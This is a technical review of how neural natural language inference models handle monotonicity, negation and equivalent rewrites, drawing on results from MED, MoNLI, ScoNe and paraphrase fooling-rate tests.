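# Failures of monotonicity and logical consistency in natural language inference models

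## The inference task, monotonicity and equivalent rewrites

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. A system receives a premise, which it takes as true, and a hypothesis, and returns one of three labels. The label is entailment if the hypothesis must then be true, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if it could be either. Researchers use the task to test language understanding because the only hard part is working out what the sentences mean, as Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) argue in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*.

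Neural networks trained for NLI now label about nine in ten benchmark pairs correctly. But many change their label when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning, or mislabel a pair when a word such as "not" or "every" reverses the direction of the inference. The networks may be using methods that have little to do with meaning, or their training data may have lacked cases of this kind. Distinguishing these explanations requires some logic and some knowledge of where the data came from.

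### Training data and models

Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which was about a hundred times larger than earlier corpora of its type. Some 2,500 crowdworkers read captions of photos that they could not see. For each caption they wrote one alternative that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false, going only by the caption and their knowledge of the world. The instructions used the caption "Two dogs are running through a field" as an example, with these answers:

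- entailment: "There are animals outdoors."
- neutral: "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
- contradiction: "The pets are sitting on a couch."

SNLI has 570,152 pairs, 550,152 of them for training. The imagined photo also settles a problem in earlier corpora, which was how to decide whether two sentences describe the same event. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both describe the same sinking. Because both captions refer to one photo, SNLI mostly treats them as descriptions of the same event. A contradiction in SNLI is therefore a pair of sentences that cannot both be true of one scene, which is a looser standard than logical inconsistency.

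Captions are a narrow kind of English, with little about time, belief or possibility. Williams and colleagues therefore built a second corpus, MultiNLI, from ten genres that include telephone conversations, travel guides, fiction and the 9/11 Commission report. It has about 433,000 pairs. The 392,702 training pairs come from five of the genres, so the other five can be used to test models on unfamiliar text. Workers again wrote three hypotheses for each premise: one "necessarily true or appropriate" whenever the premise is true, one necessarily false or inappropriate, and one that was neither. Four more workers then labelled each development and test pair, and the majority label became the official one. Individual workers' labels matched it 88.7% of the time.

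A fine-tuned entailment model is a neural network, such as BERT or DeBERTa, that first learns general patterns of language from unlabelled text and then trains further on pairs like these. The model joins the premise and hypothesis into one sequence, splits it into word pieces and represents each piece as a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each layer updates every vector using the vectors of all the other pieces in both sentences, so "dogs" in a premise can affect how the model represents "animals" in a hypothesis. A final layer produces three scores, which the softmax function converts into probabilities that add up to one. If the scores for entailment, neutral and contradiction are 3, 1 and 0, the probabilities are roughly 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the model predicts entailment.

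Training adjusts the network so that it gives the annotators' label a higher probability. The network has no built-in rules for negation or quantifiers, so if it handles them correctly, it must have learned to do so from text. The method works well on the standard benchmark, MultiNLI, where Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024) measured six such models at 87% to 91% accuracy in *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*.

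Papers from 2026 still use fine-tuned entailment models to score the output of other models. *OpenHalDet* (2026) uses one to measure how much a language model's sampled answers contradict each other, and *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses one to check single claims against evidence. *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) uses one to count how often language models' answers to Reddit questions contradict a summary of human replies. Any mistake by the entailment model directly affects such a count.

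### Monotonicity

*Supporting Context Monotonicity Abstractions in Neural NLI Models* (Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues, 2021) treats a context as a sentence with a gap in it, such as "I ate some ___ for breakfast". In this context, "I ate some apples for breakfast" entails "I ate some fruit for breakfast". The entailment is reversed in the context "I ate no ___ for breakfast", where the sentence with "fruit" entails the one with "apples".

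Write f for the sentence with the gap, and x ⊆ y for "everything that is x is also y".

- f is upward monotone if, whenever x ⊆ y, f(x) entails f(y).
- f is downward monotone if, whenever x ⊆ y, f(y) entails f(x).

Icard and Moss (2014), in *Recent Progress on Monotonicity*, define monotonicity for functions between ordered sets in general. In school algebra, for example, 7 + x rises as x rises, and −x falls. In language, phrases are ordered by inclusion and sentences by entailment. Determiners such as "every" take two phrases, the noun phrase that follows and the rest of the sentence, and each position has its own direction of monotonicity.

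| Determiner | First argument | Second argument | An inference that holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| every | downward | upward | Every dog ran fast → Every small dog ran |
| some | upward | upward | Some small dog ran fast → Some dog ran |
| no | downward | downward | No dog ran → No small dog ran fast |
| most | neither | upward | Most dogs ran fast → Most dogs ran |
| exactly n | neither | neither | none by replacement with a more general or more specific phrase |

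These entries follow from what the determiners mean. "Every A is B" is true when A ⊆ B, which still holds if A shrinks or B grows. The logician Johan van Benthem (2007), in *A Brief History of Natural Logic*, reads "Most A are B" as the statement that the As that are B outnumber the As that are not. Enlarging B keeps a true sentence of this form true, but shrinking or enlarging A can make it false. If six of ten dogs ran and the four that stayed behind were the puppies, then "Most dogs ran" is true and "Most puppies ran" is false. "Exactly" is not monotone in either position. For example, "Exactly one man ran quickly" does not entail "Exactly one man ran", because other men may have run slowly.

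Specialists disagree about some determiners. Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2019), in *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?*, list "few" as downward in both arguments, while Icard and Moss mark its first argument as neither upward nor downward. The difference makes sense if "few dogs" can mean either a small number of dogs or a small share of them. When the set of dogs shrinks, a small number stays small, but a small share may become a large one. Anyone testing a model on such a word has to pick a reading before marking an answer wrong, which is less of a problem with the determiners in the table.

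Yanaka and colleagues illustrate the pattern with "All workers joined for a French dinner". "All" behaves like "every", so "workers" is in a downward position and "joined for a French dinner" is in an upward one. Because French dinners are dinners, the sentence entails "All workers joined for a dinner". Because new workers are workers, it also entails "All new workers joined for a French dinner". Neither inference holds in reverse. For example, if all the workers joined for a dinner, it may have been an Italian one.

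Putting "not" in front of "All workers joined for a dinner" reverses both positions, because "not" is downward monotone. "Workers" was downward under "all" and becomes upward under "not all", since two reversals cancel. Hence "Not all new workers joined for a dinner" entails "Not all workers joined for a dinner", because a new worker who stayed away is still a worker who stayed away. "Dinner" changes from an upward to a downward position, so "Not all workers joined for a dinner" entails "Not all workers joined for a French dinner". Anyone who came to no dinner came to no French one. Deleting "French" therefore preserves truth in the plain sentence but not in the negated one, and a system with the rule "deleting a modifier is always safe" gets the plain pair right and the negated pair wrong.

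In longer sentences, a phrase's position can be identified as upward or downward by tracking a sign. The sign starts as plus for the whole sentence and flips at each downward position on the way in to the phrase. The phrase's position is upward if the number of flips is even and downward if it is odd. This method doesn't work for anything inside a position that is neither upward nor downward, such as the first argument of "most". In "No aardvark without a keen sense of smell can find food", an example from Icard and Moss, "keen sense of smell" is under both "without" and "no". The two flips cancel, so the sentence entails "No aardvark without a sense of smell can find food".

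The signs depend on grammatical structure, so the string of words alone does not always determine them. Van Benthem's example is "No mortal man can slay every dragon". If it means that no mortal man can slay all dragons, "dragon" is in an upward position, so the sentence implies that no mortal man can slay every animal. On a more strained reading, it means that no mortal man can slay any dragon, and "dragon" is in a downward position. To get monotonicity right in general, a network therefore has to identify both the operators and the words that fall under each one.

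### Natural logic

Aristotle's syllogisms use inference by replacing one term with a wider or narrower one, and medieval logicians studied it under the name *dictum de omni et nullo*. In the 1980s van Benthem proposed that ordinary language has a "natural logic", a set of inference rules that work close to the surface of sentences without translating them into formal notation. Víctor Sánchez Valencia developed the monotonicity part into a full calculus in 1991. That calculus handles inclusion but cannot express that two things exclude each other, so it cannot derive "Stimpy is not a poodle" from "Stimpy is a cat".

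*An extended model of natural logic* (MacCartney and Manning, 2009) defines seven relations that can hold between two words, phrases or sentences. Between sentences, each relation corresponds to one of the three NLI labels.

| Relation | Example | Label between sentences |
|---|---|---|
| equivalence | couch, sofa | entailment |
| forward entailment | crow, bird | entailment |
| reverse entailment | European, French | neutral |
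| negation (one or the other, never both) | human, nonhuman | contradiction |
| alternation (never both, possibly neither) | cat, dog | contradiction |
| cover (at least one, possibly both) | animal, nonhuman | neutral |
| independence | hungry, hippo | neutral |

Their procedure first finds a series of edits that turns the premise into the hypothesis. For each edit, it looks up the relation between the old and new words, ignoring the rest of the sentence. It then projects this relation outwards through the context, which may change it. For example, a downward position swaps forward and reverse entailment. If there are several edits, it combines their relations into one at the end.

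Deleting "French" from the workers sentence is a single edit that replaces "French dinner" with "dinner", a forward entailment. The second argument of "all" preserves this relation, so the label is entailment, whereas "not all" changes it to reverse entailment, so the label is neutral. The typical error in a downward context is therefore to confuse entailment with neutral, not to predict contradiction.

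Getting from "Stimpy is a cat" to "Stimpy is not a poodle" takes three edits. Replacing "cat" with "dog" gives alternation. Inserting "not" gives negation, and these two relations combine into forward entailment, because being a cat excludes being a dog and so entails not being a dog. Replacing "dog" with the narrower "poodle" would normally give reverse entailment, but it gives forward entailment here because the word is in the scope of "not". The two forward entailments combine into one, so the premise entails the hypothesis.

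MacCartney and Manning implemented the procedure as a program, NatLog, and ran it on the single-premise problems of FraCaS, a test suite that linguists wrote by hand. It got 70% right overall and missed only one problem in the section on quantifiers. On RTE3, a public competition with longer and messier texts, it got 59% right on a two-way choice. The method also fails to derive some simple logical laws, and long chains of edits tend to end in "independence", which gives no information. It is a poor general-purpose NLI system but a very good standard for what the right answer is when someone changes one phrase in one position, and later work on neural networks has mostly used it that way.

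### Equivalent rewrites

Monotonicity tests change what a sentence says and check whether the verdict changes correctly, while rewording tests keep the meaning fixed and check whether the verdict stays the same. An equivalent rewrite is true in exactly the same situations as the original. The rewording tests rely on the principle of substitution: if two hypotheses are true in the same situations, any label defined by truth conditions must be the same for both.

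Replacing a hypothesis with a logically equivalent one does not change the correct label. A premise entails a hypothesis when the hypothesis is true in every situation where the premise is true. Equivalent hypotheses are true in exactly the same situations, so a premise entails either both or neither. The same reasoning applies to contradiction, where the hypothesis is false in every situation where the premise is true, and to neutral, which covers the remaining cases. It also applies to other logical definitions of the labels, provided they depend only on truth conditions.

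No relation weaker than equivalence preserves all three labels. *NatLogAttack* (Zheng and Zhu, 2023) generates test pairs by natural logic and uses equivalence for every label. It also allows a more general hypothesis to replace an entailed one and a more specific hypothesis to replace a contradicted one, both of which preserve the label. However, it also allows a more specific hypothesis to replace a neutral one, which can change the label. For example, given the premise "A man without a hat is outdoors", the hypothesis "The man is a farmer" is neutral, but the more specific "The man is a farmer wearing a hat" contradicts the premise.

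A rewording test requires some assurance that the rewrite is equivalent to the original, but it doesn't require a table of determiners or a decision about what "few" means. Two sentences are equivalent when each entails the other, so Arakelyan and colleagues keep a rewrite only if the model under test predicts entailment in both directions between it and the original hypothesis. One of their examples pairs "Sweat built up upon his face" with "The sweat had built up on his face". If a model predicts that these two sentences entail each other but gives them different labels against the same premise, its own predictions are inconsistent.

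The phrase "true or appropriate" in MultiNLI's instructions might be read as covering tone, so a rewrite that changes a sentence's tone but keeps its truth conditions could arguably change the label. For plain descriptive sentences like the ones about sweat, though, a change in tone seems unlikely to turn an entailment into a contradiction.

### Two explanations and what they predict

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is tested on. On this explanation, models fail on inferences that were rare in their training data. Yanaka and colleagues point out that crowdworkers who may write whatever they like need not produce logically complex inferences, and Rozanova and colleagues describe MultiNLI as short of downward monotone examples.

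The rival explanation is unfaithful reasoning. "Faithful" usually describes explanations of a model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, discuss how to judge whether an interpretation reflects how a model reached its output. Here the word describes the model's reasoning instead. An NLI model reasons unfaithfully when it reaches a verdict by a process that does not track the meaning relation between the two sentences, even if the verdict is right. Jacovi and Goldberg want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, which also suits this use, since a network might track the relation under "some" but not under "no".

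| Evidence | If the cause is distribution shift | If the cause is unfaithful reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to new data | A modest number of examples closes the gap, the gain extends to new words and structures, and accuracy on the old benchmark holds | The gap stays open, or closes only for pairs that closely resemble the new examples |
| Behaviour on familiar data | Failures are rare on pairs like those in training | Equivalent rewrites change the verdict there too, on pairs that the model had labelled correctly |
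| Internal states | Where the model has learned the case, some internal state carries the relation between the phrases, and altering it alters the verdict as the logic predicts | Even correct verdicts do not depend on any such state |

None of these predictions is decisive alone. The one about new data comes from *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019), which fine-tunes a model on a few examples from a difficult dataset and then retests it on both the original and the difficult data. If the gap closes and the original accuracy holds, the paper attributes the gap to the original dataset. If neither accuracy changes, it attributes the gap to the model. If the original accuracy drops, the two datasets probably conflict.

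One of their own results shows how a closed gap can mislead. Retraining on a hundred examples was enough to bring a model up to its old level on a test of numerical reasoning, but that seems far too few to learn arithmetic from. In the test, 35% of the hypotheses contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those were labeled neutral. Three simple rules could score above 80%. The retrained model must therefore also be tested on new combinations of known words and structures, to check for systematic generalization.

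Rewording only the hypothesis of a MultiNLI pair keeps most of the data familiar, but a machine-written paraphrase may differ in style from anything the crowdworkers wrote, which would reintroduce some distribution shift. Still, a model that recognises an entailment only in crowdworkers' phrasing has learned something rather narrow. Researchers have two main tools for studying a model's internal states. A probe, a small classifier trained on the network's vectors, can show that information about a relation is present. In an interchange intervention, researchers copy part of the network's state from one input to another and check whether the prediction changes as it should, which comes closer to showing that the network uses the information.

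A shortcut is the hardest case to assign. It is a surface feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a likely current example.

The fine-tuned DeBERTa detector in *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* judges whether a source text supports a generated answer. Deleting the source text from the test inputs lowered its F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) from 0.91 to 0.82 overall, but only from 0.97 to 0.96 on question answering. The overall drop suggests that the detector uses the source, though its question-answering score barely depended on it.

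Engineers once built a shortcut for monotonicity into entailment systems by hand. MacCartney and Manning describe how most systems of their day penalised content that was new in the hypothesis but not deletions, which is right in upward contexts and wrong in downward ones. A network that trains almost entirely on upward cases can learn the same shortcut. Distribution shift explains where the shortcut came from, since the training data were skewed. Unfaithful reasoning is also a fair description, since the network ignores what "not" and "no" mean. The two accounts differ only on whether a network that then trains on pairs where the shortcut fails learns the relation or another shortcut that happens to fit the new pairs.

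## Test sets built on more general and more specific words

In a fixed test set for monotonicity, the hypothesis repeats the premise except for one phrase, which is more general or more specific than the phrase it replaces. The correct label then depends on whether the phrase is in an upward or downward position. Such pairs used to be scarce. Yanaka and colleagues counted 37 among the 346 problems of FraCaS and 93 among the 1,650 in the diagnostic part of GLUE, a popular collection of language tests. Two larger sets followed, the Monotonicity Entailment Dataset (MED) in 2019 and Monotonicity NLI (MoNLI) in 2020. Researchers first used them to test networks whose only NLI training data was SNLI or MultiNLI, so the early scores show what networks of that period could learn from those corpora.

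### The Monotonicity Entailment Dataset

For the larger of MED's two parts, Yanaka and colleagues took sentences from the Parallel Meaning Bank, a collection with grammatical annotations, and ran a program that marks each phrase as upward or downward. They showed crowdworkers a sentence with one marked phrase underlined and asked for three more specific replacements. For example, "Tom hardly ever listens to music" can become "Tom hardly ever listens to rock 'n' roll". The workers needed no logic for this, and they couldn't avoid the difficult constructions because the researchers chose the phrase.

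The label follows from the program's marking. A more specific phrase gives an entailment in a downward position and a non-entailment in an upward one. MED has only these two labels, so a model's "neutral" and "contradiction" both count as non-entailment. The workers wrote 15,339 hypotheses, and the researchers kept the 3,354 pairs where all three judges agreed with the computed label. They also swapped premise and hypothesis where they could, which reverses the label and gives pairs that go from specific to general. This part of MED has 4,068 pairs.

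The other 1,314 pairs, which are often more intricate, come from 11 linguistics publications, FraCaS and the GLUE diagnostic set. For example, the premise "None of the sopranos sang with fewer than three of the tenors" entails the same sentence with "male singers" in place of "tenors", because "none" and "fewer than" each reverse the direction of entailment and the two reversals cancel.

MED has 5,382 pairs: 1,820 upward, 3,270 downward and 292 non-monotone. The released file has two fewer upward pairs and two more downward ones, according to *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026). A pair's class describes the edited position, so the pair about the sopranos counts as upward even though it contains two downward operators.

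Some of the classes depend on a disputed reading of a word, as with "few". MED treats "many" as upward in both arguments, but *Selection Shapes the Boundary* (2026) points out that linguists also read it as "a large share of", and on that reading its first argument isn't upward.

Yanaka and colleagues tested BERT and four older networks that compare the words of the two sentences. One of the four, KIM, also uses a database of word relations. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

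| Model | Training data | All | Upward | Downward | Non-monotone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common label in each column | none | 50.4 | 65.5 | 63.3 | 94.9 |
| BERT | SNLI | 45.8 | 50.1 | 46.8 | 7.5 |
| BiMPM | SNLI | 54.6 | 53.5 | 57.6 | 27.4 |
| Decomposable Attention | SNLI | 51.4 | 66.1 | 42.1 | 64.4 |
| ESIM | SNLI | 53.8 | 71.1 | 45.2 | 41.8 |
| KIM | SNLI | 48.0 | 78.8 | 30.3 | 53.1 |
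| BERT | MultiNLI | 44.7 | 82.7 | 22.8 | 52.7 |

The 94.9% figure comes from the paper's counts of 277 non-entailments among 292 non-monotone pairs. The paper prints 99.3%, which doesn't match those counts.

On downward pairs, every network did worse than a program that always answers "entailment". BERT trained on MultiNLI also did worse than a program that always answers "non-entailment", which would be right 36.6% of the time. The networks that did best on upward pairs tended to do worst on downward ones. KIM got only 30.3% of downward pairs right, so its database apparently didn't help with them.

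A trade-off like this is what one would expect from a network that judges the edit and ignores its position. Suppose that a network labels a share *a* of generalising edits as entailments and a share *b* of specialising edits as non-entailments, wherever the edit occurs. These answers are right in upward positions and wrong in downward ones. About 34.5% of the upward pairs and 36.6% of the downward pairs make the phrase more general, so:

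- upward accuracy = 0.345*a* + 0.655*b*
- downward accuracy = 1 − (0.366*a* + 0.634*b*)

Whatever *a* and *b* are, the two accuracies add up to between 98% and 102%. A perfect model would reach 200%. BERT trained on MultiNLI reaches 105.5%, and ESIM has the highest sum, 116.3%. The upward and downward pairs contain different sentences, so differences in wording could shift these sums somewhat. But none of the networks is very sensitive to direction, and BERT's 82.7% on upward pairs is poor evidence that it can reason about monotonicity.

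Odd sentences don't seem to explain the gap between upward and downward accuracy. BERT scored 87.1% on upward inferences and 21.2% on downward ones in the crowdworkers' pairs, compared with 74.5% and 33.8% in the linguists' pairs, so the gap is wider on the more ordinary sentences. Unfamiliar words are also an unlikely cause, because MED shares 95% of its vocabulary with MultiNLI.

### Shorter and longer hypotheses

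Pairs that differ by an "and" or an "or" give a better idea of what BERT was doing. Adding "and danced" to "sang" makes the phrase more specific, while adding "or danced" makes it more general, but both additions make it longer. A network that relies on length will therefore make different errors from one that handles "and" and "or" correctly but ignores the position. The last column shows the accuracy of BERT trained on MultiNLI.

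| Pairs | Number | If shorter means entailed | If more general means entailed | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| upward, "and" | 175 | 100 | 100 | 94.3 |
| upward, "or" | 96 | 0 | 100 | 4.2 |
| downward, "and" | 106 | 0 | 0 | 24.5 |
| downward, "or" | 138 | 100 | 0 | 80.4 |

BERT's scores are much closer to the predictions based on sentence length. "Every man sang" entails "Every man sang or danced", but the hypothesis is longer, and BERT got only 4.2% of such pairs right. In the downward case, "Not many campers have had a sunburn or caught a cold" entails the shorter "Not many campers have caught a cold", and BERT got 80.4% of such pairs right. It seems to accept hypotheses that drop words and reject hypotheses that add them, a shortcut that engineers once built into entailment systems by hand.

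Ordinary usage may account for some of this. Yanaka and colleagues remark that people rarely conclude "I saw a dog or a small cat with green eyes" from "I saw a dog", although the inference is valid. A crowdworker might well label it neutral. Similarly, many people would take "You don't like love stories and sad endings" to mean that you like neither, whereas MED's label assumes that you might like one of them.

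But BERT also got only 18.8% on the 2,793 downward pairs that don't depend on relations between words, and most of these contain no "and" or "or". Length can't be the whole explanation either, because BERT got 81.0% on upward pairs that do depend on word relations, such as the one between "magazine" and "book", where length often gives no clue. BERT must have had some information about which word is more general, but it got 46.1% on the downward pairs of this type.

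When two operators in a sentence each reverse the direction of entailment, the reversals cancel, so a network that ignored both operators would still get the right answer. BERT got 74.2% of MED's 240 upward pairs of this kind right, but that score can overstate its ability to handle the operators.

The word "few" allows a more direct test. Of the 394 problems that every model in the study got wrong, 148 were downward inferences with "few". One had the premise "Few of the books had typical or marginal readers" and the hypothesis "Few of the books had some typical readers". The premise entails the hypothesis, because if few books had readers of either type, few had typical ones. The inference fails if "a few" replaces "few", since those books may have had only marginal readers.

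Yanaka and colleagues changed "few" to "a few" in one version of these problems and deleted it in another. BERT gave the same answers as before, although the correct answers had changed. It would have scored very well on a test containing only the "a few" versions. The researchers concluded that BERT doesn't understand the difference between the two expressions. However, they used only problems that BERT had already got wrong, so the test shows that it ignored "few" in those sentences, but not necessarily everywhere.

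The downward errors could also come from cues in the hypothesis alone. A network might, for example, treat any negative word in the hypothesis as a sign of non-entailment. To check for such cues, Yanaka and colleagues trained a BERT model on MultiNLI hypotheses without their premises. It correctly labeled 34.3% of the upward pairs, 18.3% of the downward pairs and 24.4% of all pairs.

They took this to mean that the clues in MultiNLI hypotheses don't help on MED, so models can't answer it from the hypotheses alone. But MED has two labels that are about equally common, and reversing this network's answers would make 75.6% of them correct. MED's hypotheses therefore do carry information about the label, though it points the opposite way from the information in MultiNLI's. The network's 18.3% on downward pairs is also close to the 22.8% that BERT scored with the premises, so many of BERT's errors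 could come from associating features of the hypothesis with a label.

### MoNLI and the word "not"

MoNLI is narrower than MED and easier to interpret. Geiger, Richardson and Potts built it for *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020) by editing sentences from SNLI's training data. They picked sentences at random, chose a noun in each and looked up more general and more specific nouns in WordNet, a database of word relations. A replacement had to occur in the SNLI training data and leave the sentence grammatical and coherent. They made the edits by hand and dropped any that sounded unnatural.

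One SNLI sentence gives two pairs with opposite labels. "The three children are not holding plants" becomes "The three children are not holding flowers", and each sentence serves once as the premise:

- From "plants" to "flowers", the label is entailment, because children who hold no plants hold no flowers.
- From "flowers" to "plants", the label is neutral, because the children could be holding ferns.

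Without "not", the two labels change places. MoNLI has 1,476 affirmative pairs and 1,202 pairs in which "not" applies to the replaced noun.

This design removes several of the ambiguities in MED. Swapping one noun for another hardly changes the sentence's length. Each edit gives one entailment pair and one neutral pair, so a network that always answers "neutral" gets exactly 50%. The hypothesis alone can still hold a clue, because in negated pairs the entailed sentence always has the more specific noun. The nouns and sentence frames come from SNLI, so a network trained on SNLI has seen them before. On MED, by contrast, BERT trained on SNLI got 50.1% on upward pairs and 46.8% on downward pairs, and it is hard to say whether unfamiliar sentences contributed to those scores.

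Suppose a network always recognises which noun is more general but ignores "not". It will answer "entailment" whenever the hypothesis has the more general noun, so it will score 100% on the affirmative pairs and 0% on the negated ones. If it recognises the more general noun only some of the time and scores *p* on the affirmative pairs, it should score about 1 − *p* on the negated ones. The table compares this prediction with the accuracies that Geiger and colleagues measured for models trained on SNLI alone.

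| Model | SNLI test | Affirmative pairs | Negated pairs, predicted | Negated pairs, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW (ignores word order) | 78.9 | 64.6 | 35.4 | 22.9 |
| BiLSTM | 81.6 | 73.2 | 26.8 | 37.9 |
| ESIM | 87.9 | 86.6 | 13.4 | 39.4 |
| BERT | 90.8 | 94.4 | 5.6 | 2.2 |

Of the four models, BERT scored highest on SNLI and on the affirmative pairs, but by far the lowest on the negated ones. Its score on the negated pairs was also the closest to what a network that ignores "not" should get. ESIM scored 26 points above that level, so its answers probably depended on "not" to some extent.

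BERT's answers depended very reliably on which noun was more general, since reversing them would raise its score from 2.2% to 97.8%. To score 2.2%, a network has to distinguish the two directions nearly every time and then attach the wrong label. A score near 50% would have been much less informative, because a network could get it by guessing, by giving every pair the same label, or by handling some nouns correctly and others in reverse. Guessing on 1,202 pairs would give a score between about 47% and 53% in 95% of cases.

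This reasoning assumes that BERT's wrong answers swapped "entailment" and "neutral". A model trained on SNLI can also answer "contradiction", which is never correct in MoNLI. If BERT had given that answer to every pair containing "not", it would have scored close to zero without comparing the nouns.

Results on a later test make this unlikely, at least for a newer model. *ScoNe* (She, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) includes six versions of each negated MoNLI pair, which vary in the number of negations and whether each one applies to the replaced noun. In "The cowboy did not fear anything, until he fell off a horse", for instance, "not" doesn't apply to "horse", so changing "horse" to "racehorse" has the same effect as in an affirmative sentence. The paper tested a DeBERTa model trained on MultiNLI and two other general NLI corpora.

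| Negations in each sentence | If the network ignores negation | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100 | 82.0 |
| one, not applying to the noun | 100 | 86.0 |
| two, neither applying | 100 | 81.5 |
| two, both applying | 100 | 91.0 |
| one, applying | 0 | 5.0 |
| two, only one applying | 0 | 5.0 |

DeBERTa got 86.0% when "not" was elsewhere in the sentence, so the word didn't trigger a fixed answer. It scored highest on sentences such as "There is no way that the cowboy did not fall off a horse", where two negations cancel. It got 5.0% on sentences where a single negation applies, which suggests that it got the double negations right by ignoring both.

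MoNLI can reveal a systematic error like this one but can't identify its cause. A network would score near 100% on examples without negation and near 0% on those with it whether it was unable to learn how "not" affects an inference or had never needed to. SNLI gives a network little reason to learn this, since Geiger and colleagues found only 38 examples in it with a negation in both sentences. When they trained BERT on SNLI together with MultiNLI, which has many more such examples, the scores were almost exactly the same. As they point out, those examples may still not require the kind of reasoning that MoNLI tests. MoNLI's familiar nouns and sentences rule out some forms of distribution shift, but the combination of "not" with a more general or more specific noun may still have been new to the network.

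### Later results

Scores on MED after 2019 mostly come from systems with extra training or built-in rules. In *Attentive Tree-structured Network for Monotonicity Reasoning*, Chen (2021) tested a network that follows each sentence's grammatical structure. The reported score after training on MultiNLI alone was 58.6%, with 54.7% on upward pairs and 60.4% on downward ones. The paper also lists these figures for another version of the network with different training data, so one of the entries is probably a mistake. The best version, which had extra training on monotonicity, scored 75.7%.

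The system in *Monotonicity Reasoning in the Age of Neural Foundation Models* (Chen and Gao, 2023) beat that by 17.7 points, reaching about 93%. It applies explicit monotonicity rules and uses neural networks for intermediate steps. The result is good evidence that MED's labels are mostly coherent, but weaker evidence of general language ability, because a program applying similar rules produced the labels for most of MED.

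Chen and Gao also tested several networks on a larger monotonicity test that includes MED. After training on four general NLI corpora, RoBERTa scored 50.8% and DeBERTa scored 51.1%. Prompted without examples, GPT-3 scored 48.3% and GPT-3.5 scored 56.9%. Chen and Gao describe scores like these as random performance, but I don't think the averages can establish that, because a network that scores 100% on upward pairs and 0% on downward ones also averages about 50%. Given DeBERTa's results on ScoNe, its 51.1% may well hide a large gap between upward and downward pairs.

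In *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (September 2026), Tan and Blanco trained the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa on SNLI and tested them on 200 of MoNLI's negated pairs. Both scored 6.0%, so a larger network of the same type makes much the same error. On ScoNe, the two models scored 62.8% and 64.4%, close to the 66.7% that a network would get by ignoring negation.

Tan and Blanco also prompted two small general-purpose models, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, without giving them examples. The models scored 43.5% and 48.5% on the negated pairs. Guessing would often give scores in that range on 200 pairs, and without scores on the affirmative pairs, we cannot tell whether the models were guessing, repeating one label or doing something else. The leading models of 2026 are far more capable, so we can learn little about them from these results.

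Nobody appears to have published MED or MoNLI scores for those leading models. One reason is that developers lost interest in NLI. GPT-3's developers reported low scores on an NLI benchmark in 2020, and *Lost in Inference* (2024) found no NLI benchmark in any later release paper for a large language model. MED has also been used to check programs that mark phrases as upward or downward. The program in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* agreed with MED's classes on 88.3% of the pairs, after two rounds of revision against the same data.

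The nearest evidence on a more recent model comes from a simpler task. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2026) gave models statements such as "John did not visit PlaceA" and asked whether a claim such as "John visited PlaceA" was true, false or impossible to determine. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, was nearly perfect when the statement and the claim described the same event. It got 98.9% when the relevant statement came with two irrelevant ones. Four of the seven models stayed below 60% when the events didn't match, so the task wasn't trivial for models of that size. Qwen3-8B's answers clearly depended on "not", unlike BERT's on MoNLI. But the task doesn't swap words for more general or more specific ones, so it doesn't test whether the model would also reverse the inference between "flowers" and "plants".

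## Tests that reword pairs the model already judges correctly

A network that mislabels a pair containing "few" or "not" may never have learned what the word does. Rewording tests avoid this problem by using only pairs that the network labels correctly. Researchers reword one sentence of each pair without changing its meaning and count the flips, which are the cases where the label changes. A flip is then less likely to be due to hard logic or an unfamiliar subject, because the network handled both in the original wording.

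### The two-way entailment filter

Arakelyan and colleagues tested six fine-tuned entailment models that had all trained on MultiNLI: BART, a smaller copy of it called DistilBART, RoBERTa, and DeBERTa in three sizes. The test pairs came from MultiNLI, SNLI and ANLI, a corpus whose hypotheses crowdworkers wrote specifically to fool strong models. The procedure for each model was:

1. Run the model on the test pairs and keep those it labels correctly.
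2. Ask Flan-T5-XL, a language model that follows instructions, to rephrase the hypothesis while preserving its meaning.
3. Keep the new hypothesis only if the model under test predicts entailment between it and the original in both directions.
4. Repeat until there are five different rewrites.
5. Put each rewrite in place of the original hypothesis and record the verdict.

Write M(p, h) for the model's label on premise p and hypothesis h, h₁ to h₅ for the five rewrites, and n for the number of pairs that the model originally labelled correctly. The paper defines two fooling rates:

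- relaxed fooling rate = (number of pairs where M(p, hⱼ) ≠ M(p, h) for at least one j) / n
- strict fooling rate = (number of pairs where M(p, hⱼ) is the opposite of M(p, h) for at least one j) / n

Entailment and contradiction are opposites, but neutral has no opposite, so the strict rate counts every change away from neutral. (The paper's formulas have the comparison backwards, but its explanations and results follow these definitions.) The table gives percentages averaged over the six models.

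| Test data | Accuracy on original pairs | Relaxed fooling rate | Strict fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 89.9 | 12.9 | 6.58 |
| SNLI | 86.7 | 16.5 | 10.2 |
| ANLI, round 1 | 45.3 | 41.3 | 30.0 |
| ANLI, round 2 | 31.6 | 48.5 | 31.3 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 33.0 | 48.2 | 27.0 |

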